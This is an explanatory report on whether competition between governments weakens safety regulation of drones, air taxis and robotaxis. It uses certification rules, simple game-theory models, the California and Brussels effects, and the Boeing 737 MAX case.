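# Does international regulatory competition weaken safety standards for autonomous systems?

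## What regulators approve, and what it means to weaken a standard

Regulatory competition occurs when governments change their rules, or decline to change them, because other jurisdictions might otherwise win firms, investment or prestige. Economists and lawyers have debated it for decades in corporate taxation, bank regulation and pollution limits. The debate now extends to computer-controlled machines that travel through public space, such as drones, air taxis and driverless cars. Officials and companies often say that their country must approve these machines faster because a rival already has, and critics reply that rushing will get people killed. Either claim is hard to judge without knowing what a government approves when it approves one of these machines. A reform can speed up the paperwork without making the machine less safe, or lower the safety requirements even though the paperwork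 stays the same.

### Three machines

A small drone is a pilotless aircraft, usually weighing a few kilograms, that photographs roofs, inspects power lines or carries parcels. The early rules assumed an operator who keeps the drone in sight. The main commercial goal is flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody on the ground can see what the drone might hit. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects that routine BVLOS flight could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics in the United States. Part 108, the American rule that would permit it, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

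An air taxi, or eVTOL, is a small electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and typically carries a few passengers on a short trip across a city. It is the least autonomous of the three machines. The American regulator and four partner authorities plan to start with piloted aircraft, then move to remotely piloted ones and finally to fully autonomous ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *National Aviation Authorities Network Unveils Roadmap for AAM Aircraft Type Certification* (2025), a law firm's summary.

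SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Levels 3 and 4 are the ones that matter here. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures by bringing the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over, so a car can park itself unsupervised. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, are Level 4. They work only on certain roads and in certain weather, but within those limits the passenger has no duties.

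### How a machine gets permission

The strictest route is prior approval of a design, which is most established in aviation. A type certificate is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets its safety requirements. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, accepts a company's drawings, calculations and flight tests for a four-passenger air taxi, the company receives a type certificate for that model and need not prove the design again for each copy. A type certificate alone does not authorise anyone to fly, according to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook chapter on certification. The company still needs a production certificate for the factory, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before anyone may operate it. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported on 1 December that no air taxi had earned an FAA type certificate that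 year.

If the same company wants to sell in Britain, the British regulator reviews the American certificate and decides whether to accept it, a step called validation. This spares the company a second full certification, but acceptance is not automatic. In 2025 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to bring their air-taxi requirements closer together and streamline validation, but Morgan Lewis notes that each authority keeps its independence on airworthiness requirements.

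The European Union requires prior approval for driverless cars too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities type-approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle.

In the United States, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, issues no type approvals. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards, and must take "reasonable care" in doing so, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). If NHTSA or the manufacturer later finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must carry out a recall, which means telling owners and fixing the defect. Violations can bring penalties of up to $27,168 each. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software because of how its cars navigated heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics'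 *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

US federal vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and wipers. NHTSA is only now developing standards for how well an automated system drives, so a company that installs its software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval of the software before carrying passengers.

States and cities fill part of that gap with permits for the operator. Traditionally the federal government regulated the vehicle, states licensed the driver and local governments regulated the use of the road, but self-driving cars have blurred those roles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. California has the most developed permit system. Under rules that it adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial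 service. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), puts the required mileage for each testing phase at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions after granting the permit. Some cities want such powers too, and Washington, D.C. has considered a cap on the number of robotaxis.

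An exemption is permission to operate without meeting a specific requirement, usually with conditions and a limit on numbers. For example, in July 2026 NHTSA let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 cars a year that lack some of the equipment the standards require. Regulators often use "waiver" for a narrower exemption, such as permission for one operator to fly a drone beyond their line of sight.

Several of these routes now call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The United Nations' rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 according to UN News (2026), require one. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) divides the safety case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence.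 A claim might be that the car will not hit a pedestrian standing in the road at night. The argument might be that the car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and its sensors detect a person at 60 metres. The evidence would be the track tests, simulations and road logs behind both distances. An assessor could challenge any of it, for example by asking whether the test pedestrians wore dark clothes or the road was wet.

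### What governments compete for

Governments compete most obviously for firms, which bring test sites with them. Until 2025, an American programme let foreign manufacturers import small numbers of non-compliant vehicles to test on public streets, but it excluded domestic factories, which had to seek a waiver that could take years. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters* reports that American companies often built their experimental cars abroad and shipped them home. NHTSA opened the programme to domestic makers in April 2025. A government facing this problem is competing for engineers and workshops as much as for finished products.

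A certificate that foreign regulators readily validate is worth more to a manufacturer than one that allows sales in only one market. This gives governments a reason to agree on requirements as well as a reason to undercut each other.

Officials also constantly mention the benefit of being first, which is harder to value. Sean Duffy, the US Transportation Secretary, announced the 2025 changes by invoking the Moon landing and "an innovation race with China". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, promised in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that the United States would continue to lead the world in the technology. Statements like these show that officials find the race useful to talk about. They are weak evidence that the race caused the changes, since an administration that wanted to deregulate anyway would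 talk the same way.

### Five things that can change

A government that changes a safety rule can change the level of safety it requires. Aviation regulators often express this level as a safety objective, the highest probability of catastrophic failure they will accept, such as one in a billion flight hours. The UN's "careful human driver" standard also sets a level, though a vaguer one.

A regulator can also change the evidence it requires without changing its rules. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes these as separate steps. Early on, the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must satisfy. Later, the applicant drafts plans specifying the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance with each rule, and the FAA decides whether those plans are sound. Two regulators could therefore adopt the same certification basis and still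 accept very different evidence.

The 50,000 miles California requires in a testing phase can expose clumsy driving, but they cannot establish that a robotaxi rarely kills. American roads see very roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving. A robotaxi ten times as deadly as the average human driver would therefore be expected to cause about 0.006 deaths in 50,000 miles, so it would almost certainly finish the phase without killing anyone. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the safety case. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the state chose to ask for a description of how the evidence supports that case rather than for all the evidence, which can be technical and voluminous. It is debatable whether that is enough proof, but the required level of safety is the same either way.

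A government can also change who is exempt, by raising a cap, widening the class of eligible firms or letting a temporary permission continue. It can change how quickly it makes decisions, what companies must report after a crash and how soon, and what the regulator can do in response. For example, the American order of April 2025 kept the five-day deadline for reporting crashes that involve a death or a hospital trip, but generally excused companies from reporting minor property damage when the car was running a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise.

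The rest of this report uses "stringency" to mean the first two of these together, the level required and the proof demanded. Speed is separate, though people often confuse it with stringency.

### Why faster is not the same as looser

Suppose a regulator requires 40 tests of an air taxi, including a fire test of the battery pack. Ten engineers take 36 months to review the results, which is 360 engineer-months of work, or nine per test.

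If the government hires twenty more engineers, thirty people do the same 360 engineer-months of work in 12 months. The company gets its answer two years sooner, and the aircraft has passed everything it would have passed before. If the government instead keeps its ten engineers and drops the battery fire test, the review gets shorter by less than a month, but an aircraft whose battery burns can now receive a certificate.

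In an intermediate case, a minister tells the same ten engineers to finish all 40 tests in 12 months. The rulebook is unchanged and the public announcement is the same as that of the government that hired more staff, but each test now gets three engineer-months of attention instead of nine. This may lose nothing if the old process was full of waiting, but the proof becomes weaker if reviewers start to accept results they would once have questioned. An outsider cannot tell which has happened from the dates alone, and needs to know about staffing or how many problems the reviewers catch. When NHTSA widened its exemption programme in 2025, sceptics told Scientific American that the extra applications could stretch an agency that had just been through budget cuts and layoffs.

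### When a change counts as erosion

A sensible test of whether a change weakens a standard is whether it allows machines more likely to hurt people than the old rule did, or makes it harder for the regulator to detect them. Lowering the required level of safety weakens the standard almost by definition. Requiring less proof weakens it if the missing evidence would have revealed a problem. Deciding faster weakens it only if regulators also examine the machine less closely, as with the overworked engineers.

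Whether an exemption weakens a standard depends on its terms. NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption on the legal ground that the car would be at least as safe overall as a compliant one (*Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*). If that finding is right, the exemption has not weakened safety standards. But the finding is a judgement about a new kind of car, and a cap on the number of cars limits the damage if it is wrong. An exemption expanded beyond its cap without better evidence starts to look like a lower standard.

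Changes to reporting rules deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, particularly in the United States, where much of the checking happens after sale. A recall system with poor crash data is weak, whatever the equipment standards require. But requiring fewer reports can also produce more useful data. California used to make companies report every time a test car's automated mode switched off, including precautionary and routine cases. The DMV dropped this requirement in 2026 because it found that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now collects reports of failures that stop the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and stranded vehicles. Companies had lobbied for the change, which is a reason to examine it closely, but the new data seem more useful than the old.

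Repealed requirements need the same care. The federal brake standard requires a foot pedal, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains, and in 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop that requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. This would remove a rule, but the pedal's purpose is to let a driver stop the car, and these cars have no driver. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* makes clear that the required stopping distances would stay the same. A separate proposal to drop the gear-position display from these cars is an easier case, because there is no driver who needs to read it.

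The brake pedal is a harder case than the gear display because the old standard implicitly assumed that a licensed human would decide when to press it. NHTSA's proposal preserves the car's ability to stop on command but does not establish that the software will give the command in time. The agency acknowledges that it is developing those requirements separately. Removing the pedal therefore does little by itself to weaken the standard. The larger concern is how many such cars will be on the road before a federal standard for driving competence exists.

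A government can hardly weaken a standard it never had, so rules for new machines need a different baseline. For aircraft that fit no existing class, section 21.17(b) of the US aviation regulations has the FAA apply suitable parts of its existing airworthiness rules or write criteria that provide "an equivalent level of safety". By that measure, an air taxi should be compared with the aeroplanes or helicopters that the same authority already certifies, and a robotaxi with a competent human driver. A country's first rule for a machine can therefore be too lax even though it adds requirements where there were none.

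## The argument that faster foreign approvals lower safety standards

The worry that a rival's quick approval will lower safety standards at home is a version of an older idea, the race to the bottom. In such a race, one government loosens its standards, others follow, and all end up worse off, with weaker standards than they would choose alone. This could happen without any government being reckless or corrupt, because each would be making a sensible decision given what the others had done.

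### How the pressure builds

Suppose countries A and B are both reviewing air taxis, and B approves one first, on weaker safety evidence. Before that approval, A's regulator faced little pressure to hurry, because nobody could point to what the public was missing. Now manufacturers and journalists can point to passengers flying over B's capital.

Firms in A then tell their government that they will move their flight tests to B, and perhaps later the factory. Such threats are sometimes real, as with the experimental cars that American companies built abroad. Even a firm that stays can argue that it will fall behind, because B's manufacturers are collecting flight data and taking orders while A's wait. If an early lead lasts, A could lose the industry even if no factory moves.

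Regulators usually have good reason to be cautious, because a crash soon after an approval is a scandal. When another country approves a system first, delaying approval can cause a scandal too. If a factory opens abroad, people can see where it went and how many jobs it created, and they blame the regulator, but the crashes that a battery test prevents go unnoticed.

The harm from a weaker test also tends to come late. Suppose that dropping a test lets through an aircraft that fails catastrophically once in 10 million flight hours, when the safety objective is once in a billion. A first fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, has about a 4% chance of a catastrophe in four years, so the minister who dropped the test will very probably leave office before one happens. Once 10,000 of the aircraft are flying, the same flaw causes about one catastrophe a year, against one a century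 under the original objective, and some of the dead will be people on the ground.

### A game with two regulators

Suppose, for illustration, that the air-taxi industry in countries A and B is worth 4 units in total. If both have strict rules or both have lax ones, each gets 2. If one is laxer, it gets all 4. A strict rule also prevents accidents that would do 1 unit of harm to a country's residents, so each country's payoff is its share of the industry, plus 1 if its rule is strict.

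| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by staying strict and 4 by loosening. If B is lax, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by loosening. A therefore does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both loosen and get 2 when both would get 3 by staying strict. The two countries still split the industry evenly, but more people get hurt.

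*The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) recounts a version of this argument about pollution. Two American states start with standards at seven on a ten-point scale, undercut each other to attract factories, and end at four with the same total number of factories. A federal minimum could return both to seven. Aviation regulators in two different countries have no shared government above them, so they would need a treaty, which each could gain by breaking.

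The result depends on all four numbers. If the 4 falls to 2.5, perhaps because foreign buyers distrust aircraft that a lax regulator has approved, A prefers to stay strict if B is strict, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to loosen if B is lax. Two outcomes are then stable, both governments strict or both lax, and which one occurs depends on what each believes about the other. A false rumour that one is lowering its standards could be enough to start the loosening.

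If the payoff when both countries are lax were 0.5 instead of 2, because crashes in both frightened passengers away from air taxis altogether, A would do better to stay strict when B is lax. Each country would still gain by loosening when its rival is strict, so one would end up lax and the other strict.

Raising the 1 to 2.5 means the strict country keeps most of its industry. That change alone would also leave one country strict and one lax. But industry that stays in A cannot also move to B, so the 4 must fall to 2.5 as well, and both countries then do best to stay strict. With these numbers, a country gains from loosening its standards only if it captures more than half of its rival's industry.

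In the last variation, the 3 drops to 1.5, because the strict rules cost more than the accidents they prevent. Both countries still loosen their rules, and both end up better off, with 2 instead of 1.5. An outsider would see the same events as in the original game, with two governments relaxing their rules one after the other. Much of the academic argument about races to the bottom is about whether a given case looks like the first table or this variation.

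### From company charters to pollution limits

The idea took shape in American company law. New Jersey and Delaware relaxed their restrictions on corporate charters, the documents that create a company, which put pressure on other states to do the same. In a 1933 Supreme Court case, Justice Louis Brandeis described the states' competition as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974, law professor William Cary argued that the states were competing to please managers at shareholders' expense. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted a federal minimum standard.

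Ralph Winter replied that investors would punish companies that chose a state with bad law. Their share prices would fall, making it harder for them to raise money and easier for others to take them over. As Swire points out, Cary and Winter agreed that competition made the law more lenient and disagreed only about whether that was bad. Swire therefore distinguishes a "race to laxity" from a "race to undesirability".

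Winter's defence works only if the people harmed by a lax rule can penalise companies for it. Shareholders can sell their shares, and air-taxi passengers can perhaps avoid a model once it has a poor record. A pedestrian underneath a delivery drone has no such choice, so the defence is much weaker for the machines discussed here than for company charters.

Economists worked out a more exact mechanism for taxes. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) reviews models from the 1980s in which local governments can raise money only by taxing capital that can move elsewhere. A town that raises its tax counts the lost investment as a cost, even though another town gains it, so every town tends to tax and spend too little. These towns also have a reason to regulate pollution loosely, because each factory they attract adds to the tax base.

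The same economist had earlier reached a very different result. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Schwab modelled places that compete for capital through a tax rate and an environmental standard. More capital raises local wages, and a looser standard attracts capital. In the model, each place charges firms just enough to cover the public services they use, and tightens its standard until the next step would cost more in wages than residents think it is worth. For example, residents vote for cleaner air that costs each of them $200 a year in wages if it is worth $300 to them, but reject a further step that costs $300 and is worth $200. No place then undercuts its neighbours, because the extra wages would be worth less to residents than the harm from the extra pollution.

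Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, explains that a government that collects more from a factory than it spends on services for it will set standards too lax, to attract more factories, while one that subsidises factories will set them too strict, to limit its losses. Prestige probably has the same effect as the extra tax revenue, because a minister who gains standing each time the country is first to approve an autonomous system has a reason to approve more than residents would want.

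### Revesz's reply

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, brought the Oates and Schwab result into the legal debate in 1992. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates the argument in four steps. States that compete for industry are selling the right to locate there, and competition among sellers is normally good. In the leading economic model, this competition produces efficient standards. Where states behave strategically, they may set standards that are too strict as easily as too lax. Even if standards are too lax, fixing one centrally will push the competition somewhere else.

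The third step seriously weakens the assumption that rivalry must lower safety. A dominant firm can get lax rules from places that want it, but a place that firms cannot do without can impose rules that are too strict. In industries where large plants are much cheaper to run than small ones, rules can end up too lax or too strict, depending on plant and transport costs. Air taxis have few manufacturers and a few very large potential markets, so manufacturers and governments could both plausibly have this kind of bargaining power.

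Revesz imagines one state with weak pollution rules and strong worker protection, and another with the reverse. If the federal government forces both to control pollution strictly, the first state has an incentive to cut worker protection to keep its firms. By the same logic, a treaty that set a common safety objective for air taxis might push countries to compete by accepting weaker evidence of safety, loosening crash reporting rules or offering subsidies.

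Swire mainly objects that Oates and Schwab assume officials know exactly how many factories a looser rule will attract and how much pollution will follow, and want only what residents want. In practice, officials have to guess at these effects, and organised industries lobby them harder than scattered residents do. Regulators of new machines such as air taxis have to guess more than most, because these machines have no long accident record. Revesz answers that politicians who undervalue health will do so even if no firm can move, so the failure is political and isn't caused by a race between jurisdictions.

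The distinction is correct, but the two failures can depend on each other. In a version of the original game, a lax rule costs a country's residents 5 units instead of 1, but the minister counts only 1 because most of the crashes will come after the next election. If firms cannot move, the minister keeps the strict rule because loosening it wins nothing. If firms can move and the minister counts all 5 units, the minister also keeps the strict rule, because loosening it wins only 2 units of industry. The minister loosens the rule only when firms can move and the minister discounts the harm, so someone who studied either failure alone would wrongly conclude that the strict rule would survive. When both countries loosen their rules, each gets 2 instead of 7.

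The Oates and Schwab result also requires many small governments that do not react to one another. This assumption fits towns competing for factories better than it fits the American, European and Chinese aviation authorities, which watch each other closely. Oates calls the theory inconclusive and says the size of the effect matters as much as its direction, since a race could turn out to be "very short and inconsequential". Evidence from American states is mixed too. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, find the pattern the theory predicts in 35 years of mining and air-pollution enforcement, while several studies Oates reviews do not find it.

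### Standards that never rise

Competition can also cause regulatory chill, in which a government keeps a standard it would otherwise raise because it fears falling behind other countries. In the game, this happens when both countries start with lax standards. Each would prefer that both be strict, but the first to tighten alone lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1. So neither tightens, and critics have no amendment or repeal to point to.

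Swire gives the early example of northern American states, which were slow to restrict child labour because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. Federal minimum standards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941, removed that reason for waiting.

Neumayer (2001), in *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?*, explains that regulatory chill is hard to prove because it is a claim about something that did not happen, so statistics on changes in the law cannot settle it. Neumayer relies on case histories, mostly about energy taxes. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon dioxide, but the proposal's first article made the tax conditional on other rich countries adopting something similar. The tax was still not in force when Neumayer wrote. In the United States, President Clinton's energy tax failed after industry groups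 warned that it would cost jobs and drive capital abroad.

The European case is much better evidence than the American one because the Commission wrote its fear of competitors into the text. Oil companies would have opposed a tax on oil even without foreign competitors, so their warnings do not show that competition killed Clinton's plan. Two decades after Neumayer's work, *Tariff liberalization and product standards* (Aisbett and Silberberger, 2021) still found "remarkably little empirical evidence" on whether freer trade chills health and safety standards.

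Neumayer expects chill to be worst for problems like climate change, where the country that acts pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Chill should be weaker for robotaxis, because a strict rule mostly protects people in the country that adopts it. But many rules for autonomous machines do not exist yet, and chill could keep them from being written. The missing American standard for how well a driverless car must drive may be an example. The delay could come from fear of China, a shortage of staff or uncertainty about what to require, and it would look the same in each case. To show chill, a historian would need evidence like the Commission's first article, such as a draft or memo that ties the American rule to what China does.

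A shared minimum standard is also less effective against regulatory chill than against a race to the bottom. As Neumayer notes, a country that wants to exceed the minimum still has to worry about competitors that only meet it.

### Two camps with the same theory

Many people who want faster approvals agree with those who fear them that foreign competition pushes regulators to move faster. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy invoked the race with China to justify the 2025 changes to American car rules. Days later, Loyola (2025) warned in *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that China was developing a favourable policy framework faster and that "America must move quickly".

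The critics accept that the race changes policy but object to the changes. Condon (2025), in *The Trump administration is so hell-bent on winning the self-driving car race*, reported that safety watchdogs had feared the government would scrap its crash-reporting rule, but it only trimmed the rule. In its headline, Fortune described the government as "cutting 'red tape' around safety rules" to win.

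The two camps disagree mainly about whether strict rules are worth keeping. The critics think they are. Loyola expects driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers, so a strict rule that delays them costs lives, and two countries that both loosen their rules may both gain. Neither camp has much reason to ask whether the foreign rival really caused the looser rules, since the idea of a race gives officials a justification and critics a warning that is easy to explain. Their agreement that it did makes the claim less credible than agreement between opponents usually would, because the critics are largely taking the officials at their word.

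### Where the assumptions are plausible

Competition between regulators can lower safety standards only if companies can move or would permanently lose business while waiting for approval. Drone companies can easily move their tests because drones are small. A robotaxi company can test and build cars abroad, but it must operate in Phoenix to carry passengers there. A country with many potential riders therefore keeps much of the business however strict its rules are, and its officials have more reason to fear that foreign companies will get a head start than that domestic ones will leave.

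The harm also has to fall on people the decision-maker can ignore, or come too late to matter politically. Delayed harm is most plausible for aircraft, because a serious flaw can stay hidden for years in a small fleet. Flaws in cars show up sooner. A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 125 million miles a year. If they were ten times as deadly per mile as human drivers, they would kill about 16 people in the first year, while the officials who approved them were still in their jobs.

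Finally, the argument holds only if a country can loosen approval without losing too many foreign sales. If other authorities refuse to validate an air-taxi certificate that rests on thin evidence, the gain from loosening is smaller than the 4 in the table, and may be too small to justify it. A country whose home market can fill its manufacturers' order books has less to lose from such refusals than a small country that depends on exports.

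## The argument that competition leaves standards intact or raises them

People who doubt that there is a race to the bottom start from the fact that exporters must satisfy regulators in the countries they sell to. A company can escape a rule about factories by moving its factory, but a rule about what may be sold in a country applies wherever the product is made. If that country has many customers and making a second version of the product is expensive, the company may sell the stricter version everywhere, including in countries that never adopted the rule.

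### How a strict rule spreads

David Vogel, a retired professor at the University of California, Berkeley, named this the California effect. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.* (Ma and Woods, 2022) reports that his main example is the state's regulation of car emissions. Californians buy a great many cars, and car makers save money by building to one specification.

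The law professor Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) gives five conditions for it, including a large market, judged by how much a foreign firm sells there compared with elsewhere. European rules on toxic and recyclable materials in cars had little effect on American car makers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, but Japanese and Korean makers adapted to them. The regulator must also have the expertise to write good rules and the power to shut out firms that break them. The government must want strict rules and apply them to something unlikely to move away, such as consumers, because a company can incorporate in another country or sail its ships under another flag.

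Bradford calls the fifth condition non-divisibility, which means that the firm cannot cheaply or lawfully follow different rules in different places. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead despite American approval, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. More often the obstacle is cost, as when Dow Chemical announced that all its production would follow the EU's chemicals rules, wherever it sold the product. By contrast, film distributors easily sell different DVDs in different regions, and European labour rules do not protect the same employer's workers in Asia.

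A strict rule can then enter foreign law too, because exporters that have already paid to meet it have a reason to lobby for it at home, where competitors that sell only locally still build a cheaper version. If one large market is strict about batteries and another about bird collisions, a manufacturer with a single design has to satisfy both, and ends up with a safer aircraft than either government required.

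### One design or two

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 air taxis a year, 40 in a country that requires a fireproof battery enclosure and 60 in countries that do not. Each aircraft earns a profit of $500,000 without the enclosure. The enclosure adds $100,000 to the cost of an aircraft, and buyers elsewhere will not pay extra for it. Making a second version costs $10 million a year in separate testing, parts and training.

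If every aircraft has the enclosure, the manufacturer earns $400,000 on each, or $40 million in all. If it builds two versions, it earns $16 million in the strict country and $30 million elsewhere, less the $10 million, which leaves $36 million. If it abandons the strict country, it earns $30 million. It therefore puts the enclosure in every aircraft, and passengers in the other countries get protection their governments did not require.

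Changing one number at a time gives different results (profits in millions of dollars a year):

| | One strict design | Two designs | Leave the strict country | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 36 | 30 | One strict design |
| Enclosure costs $200,000 | 30 | 32 | 30 | Two designs |
| Second version costs $2 million a year | 40 | 44 | 30 | Two designs |
| Total sales of 1,000 a year | 400 | 450 | 300 | Two designs |
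| Strict country buys only 10 of the 100 | 40 | 39 | 45 | Leave |

Building one strict design is more profitable than building two designs if fitting the enclosure to aircraft that don't need it costs less than running a second version. In the starting case, the extra enclosures cost $6 million and a second version costs $10 million. Building the strict design must also be more profitable than leaving the strict country's market. Here, that requires the strict country to buy more than a fifth of the aircraft, because the enclosure takes a fifth of the profit on each one.

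A strict rule can spread while fleets are small but stop spreading once they are large, because developing a second version without the enclosure has a fixed cost, while the savings grow with every aircraft sold.

Making a second version of a product is unusually expensive in aviation, which favours a single design. The approval programme for Boeing's 737 MAX 10, a larger version of an airliner already in service, took nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). A robotaxi company may need only a different software setting to make its cars leave wider gaps in one country than in another, which puts it closer to the third row of the table.

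When the manufacturer builds two versions, the strict country still gets its enclosures, so its standard stays in place but does not spread. The strict country has a reason to weaken its standard only in the case in the last row.

### Evidence from cars and factories

Car emissions rules have spread much as Vogel's idea predicts. In *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, Saikawa (2013) studied their adoption in 129 countries over two decades and found a race to the top that included poor countries. Saikawa attributes this to governments trying to keep their industries competitive abroad. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* similarly reports that developing countries exporting more cars and parts to strict markets tend to have stricter emissions rules.

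Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked instead at what industries in American states spent on controlling pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role. The two results are compatible if the effect works mainly through products. Cars sold in California must meet its emissions standards, but a steel mill in Ohio can sell steel there without meeting California's rules on factory emissions.

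An exported air taxi must meet the battery standards of the country that buys it, just as an exported car must meet that country's exhaust standards. A limit on how many drones one person may supervise is more like a limit on factory emissions, because a company can follow it in one country and ignore it in the next.

### Certificates that other countries must accept

In aviation, a second pressure comes from regulators themselves. When a regulator validates a foreign type certificate, it chooses how much of the original review to repeat. If it trusts the authority that issued the certificate, it looks mainly at new features and points where the two countries' rules differ. If it does not, it can ask for its own tests.

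Suppose country A drops a battery test, saving one of its manufacturers three months. If the regulator in an importing country, B, finds out, it can demand the test anyway and may start to question the rest of the manufacturer's file. This also hurts A's other manufacturers, whose certificates come from the same authority. Established exporters therefore have a reason to oppose lower standards at home, even when a start-up would welcome them.

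The threat works only if B learns that A has weakened its standards, has engineers capable of an independent review, and has enough buyers to matter to A's manufacturers. A small authority that accepts American or European findings because it cannot afford its own reviews puts no pressure on anyone.

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Will Hunt used interviews with people in the field to look for a race to the bottom in this industry. In *Research summary*, Gupta (2020) reports that Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and instead described a "gentle race to the top."

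Hunt explains this largely in commercial terms. After a crash, a manufacturer faces fines and loses contracts and reputation, and passengers are frightened away from the whole industry, so companies avoid competing on safety claims. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Companies also share information about their mistakes and voluntarily pay for testing. They were introducing AI first in route planning and maintenance, and were reluctant to let it fly aircraft until regulators had settled how to assess it.

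This is useful evidence about aviation in 2020, when few companies were asking regulators to approve AI that flies passengers. A start-up with one aircraft and dwindling funds has less to lose than Airbus if the industry is damaged, and Hunt found that slow certification was already straining firms' finances. Interviews are also a weak source here because people who take pride in their industry's safety may sincerely describe it as careful while the scrutiny behind a particular approval is weakening, as had happened at Boeing.

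### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus announced an airliner with larger, more efficient engines. The MAX's new engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

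On one reading, commercial rivalry weakened the scrutiny that should have caught the flaw in MCAS. The FAA delegates some certification work to the manufacturer's employees. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found that the FAA could not assess MCAS properly because of its "limited involvement", and that Boeing staff doing the delegated work had faced "undue pressures". Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major" rather than hazardous or catastrophic, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

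The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed production pressure at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it supervised. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel had criticised the FAA's oversight a year earlier, so that criticism does not depend on the Democrats' report.

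This is a clear example of proof of compliance becoming weaker while the rules stayed the same. It is a poorer example of competition between governments, because the rivals were two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus. These findings contain no evidence that American officials relaxed their scrutiny because European officials had relaxed theirs.

The other reading rests on what regulators did after the second crash. On 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, the FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, and China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded it on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was among the last to ground it, on 13 March, the same day as Canada.

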